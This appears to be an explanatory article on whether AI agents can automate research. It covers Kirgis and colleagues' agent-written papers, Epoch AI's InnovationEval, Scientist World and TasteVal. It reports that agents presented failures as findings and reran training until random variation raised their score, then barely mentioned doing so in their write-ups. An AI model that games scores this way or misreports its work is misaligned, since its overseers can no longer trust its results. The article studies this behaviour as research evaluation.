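Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given unfamiliar data. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and more for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results on a conference scale from 1 to 6.

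One paper scored a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had reviewed the literature, debugged their machines and run hundreds of experiments without help with the engineering. Their early hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they rejected promising ideas after small, weak tests and presented the failures as findings. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Repeating one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software led to similar failures.

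The argument predicts this pattern of good engineering and poor judgment. However, the agents also failed at things that are trivial to check. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, and both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent. Trouble following instructions and managing time over several days could explain much of the outcome, whether or not the goal was checkable. The sample is also tiny, the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and the original authors had spent months on the same questions.

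In 15 rounds of revision, the reviewing agent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The writing agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents may be better at judging research than producing it, and a reliable judge could supply rewards for training. But both papers deserved rejection, so the results can't show whether the reviewer recognises quality or rejects everything.

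InnovationEval, a test by Epoch AI, gave agents a research goal with a score attached. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better way of training language models. The baseline was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, or 15% after adjusting for its slower training and removing gains outside the task's scope. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and their write-ups mentioned this only in passing or not at all.

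A missing check can't explain these results, because the agents could measure their scores. They could also game the measurement, but the larger problem was probably carrying out the research. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, newer models that had apparently learned about SDPO in training, also fell short of the original result. So did Fable 5 when it had the paper's text. Each idea took a lot of resources to test, which makes this a case of slow feedback as much as of open-ended work. SDPO is also a single human project that succeeded, so the comparison leaves out the ones that failed.

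Agents have done much better on other scored research tasks. In *Scientist World* (2026), they beat a reproduction of the original paper's method in 84% of attempts to improve on it and 74% of attempts to innovate. But a high score doesn't require an original idea. *TasteVal* (2026) classified 540 submissions from 18 models on AI research tasks and counted none as invented rather than adapted from existing methods. A search of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs also found none.

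To isolate the effect of a verifier, researchers would need to give the same agents projects of similar length, cost and difficulty, with a reliable score available for only half of them. Neither Kirgis and colleagues' study nor InnovationEval does this, so the lag in their results could come from the length of the work, the cost of experiments or a shortage of original ideas, as well as from the lack of a verifier.
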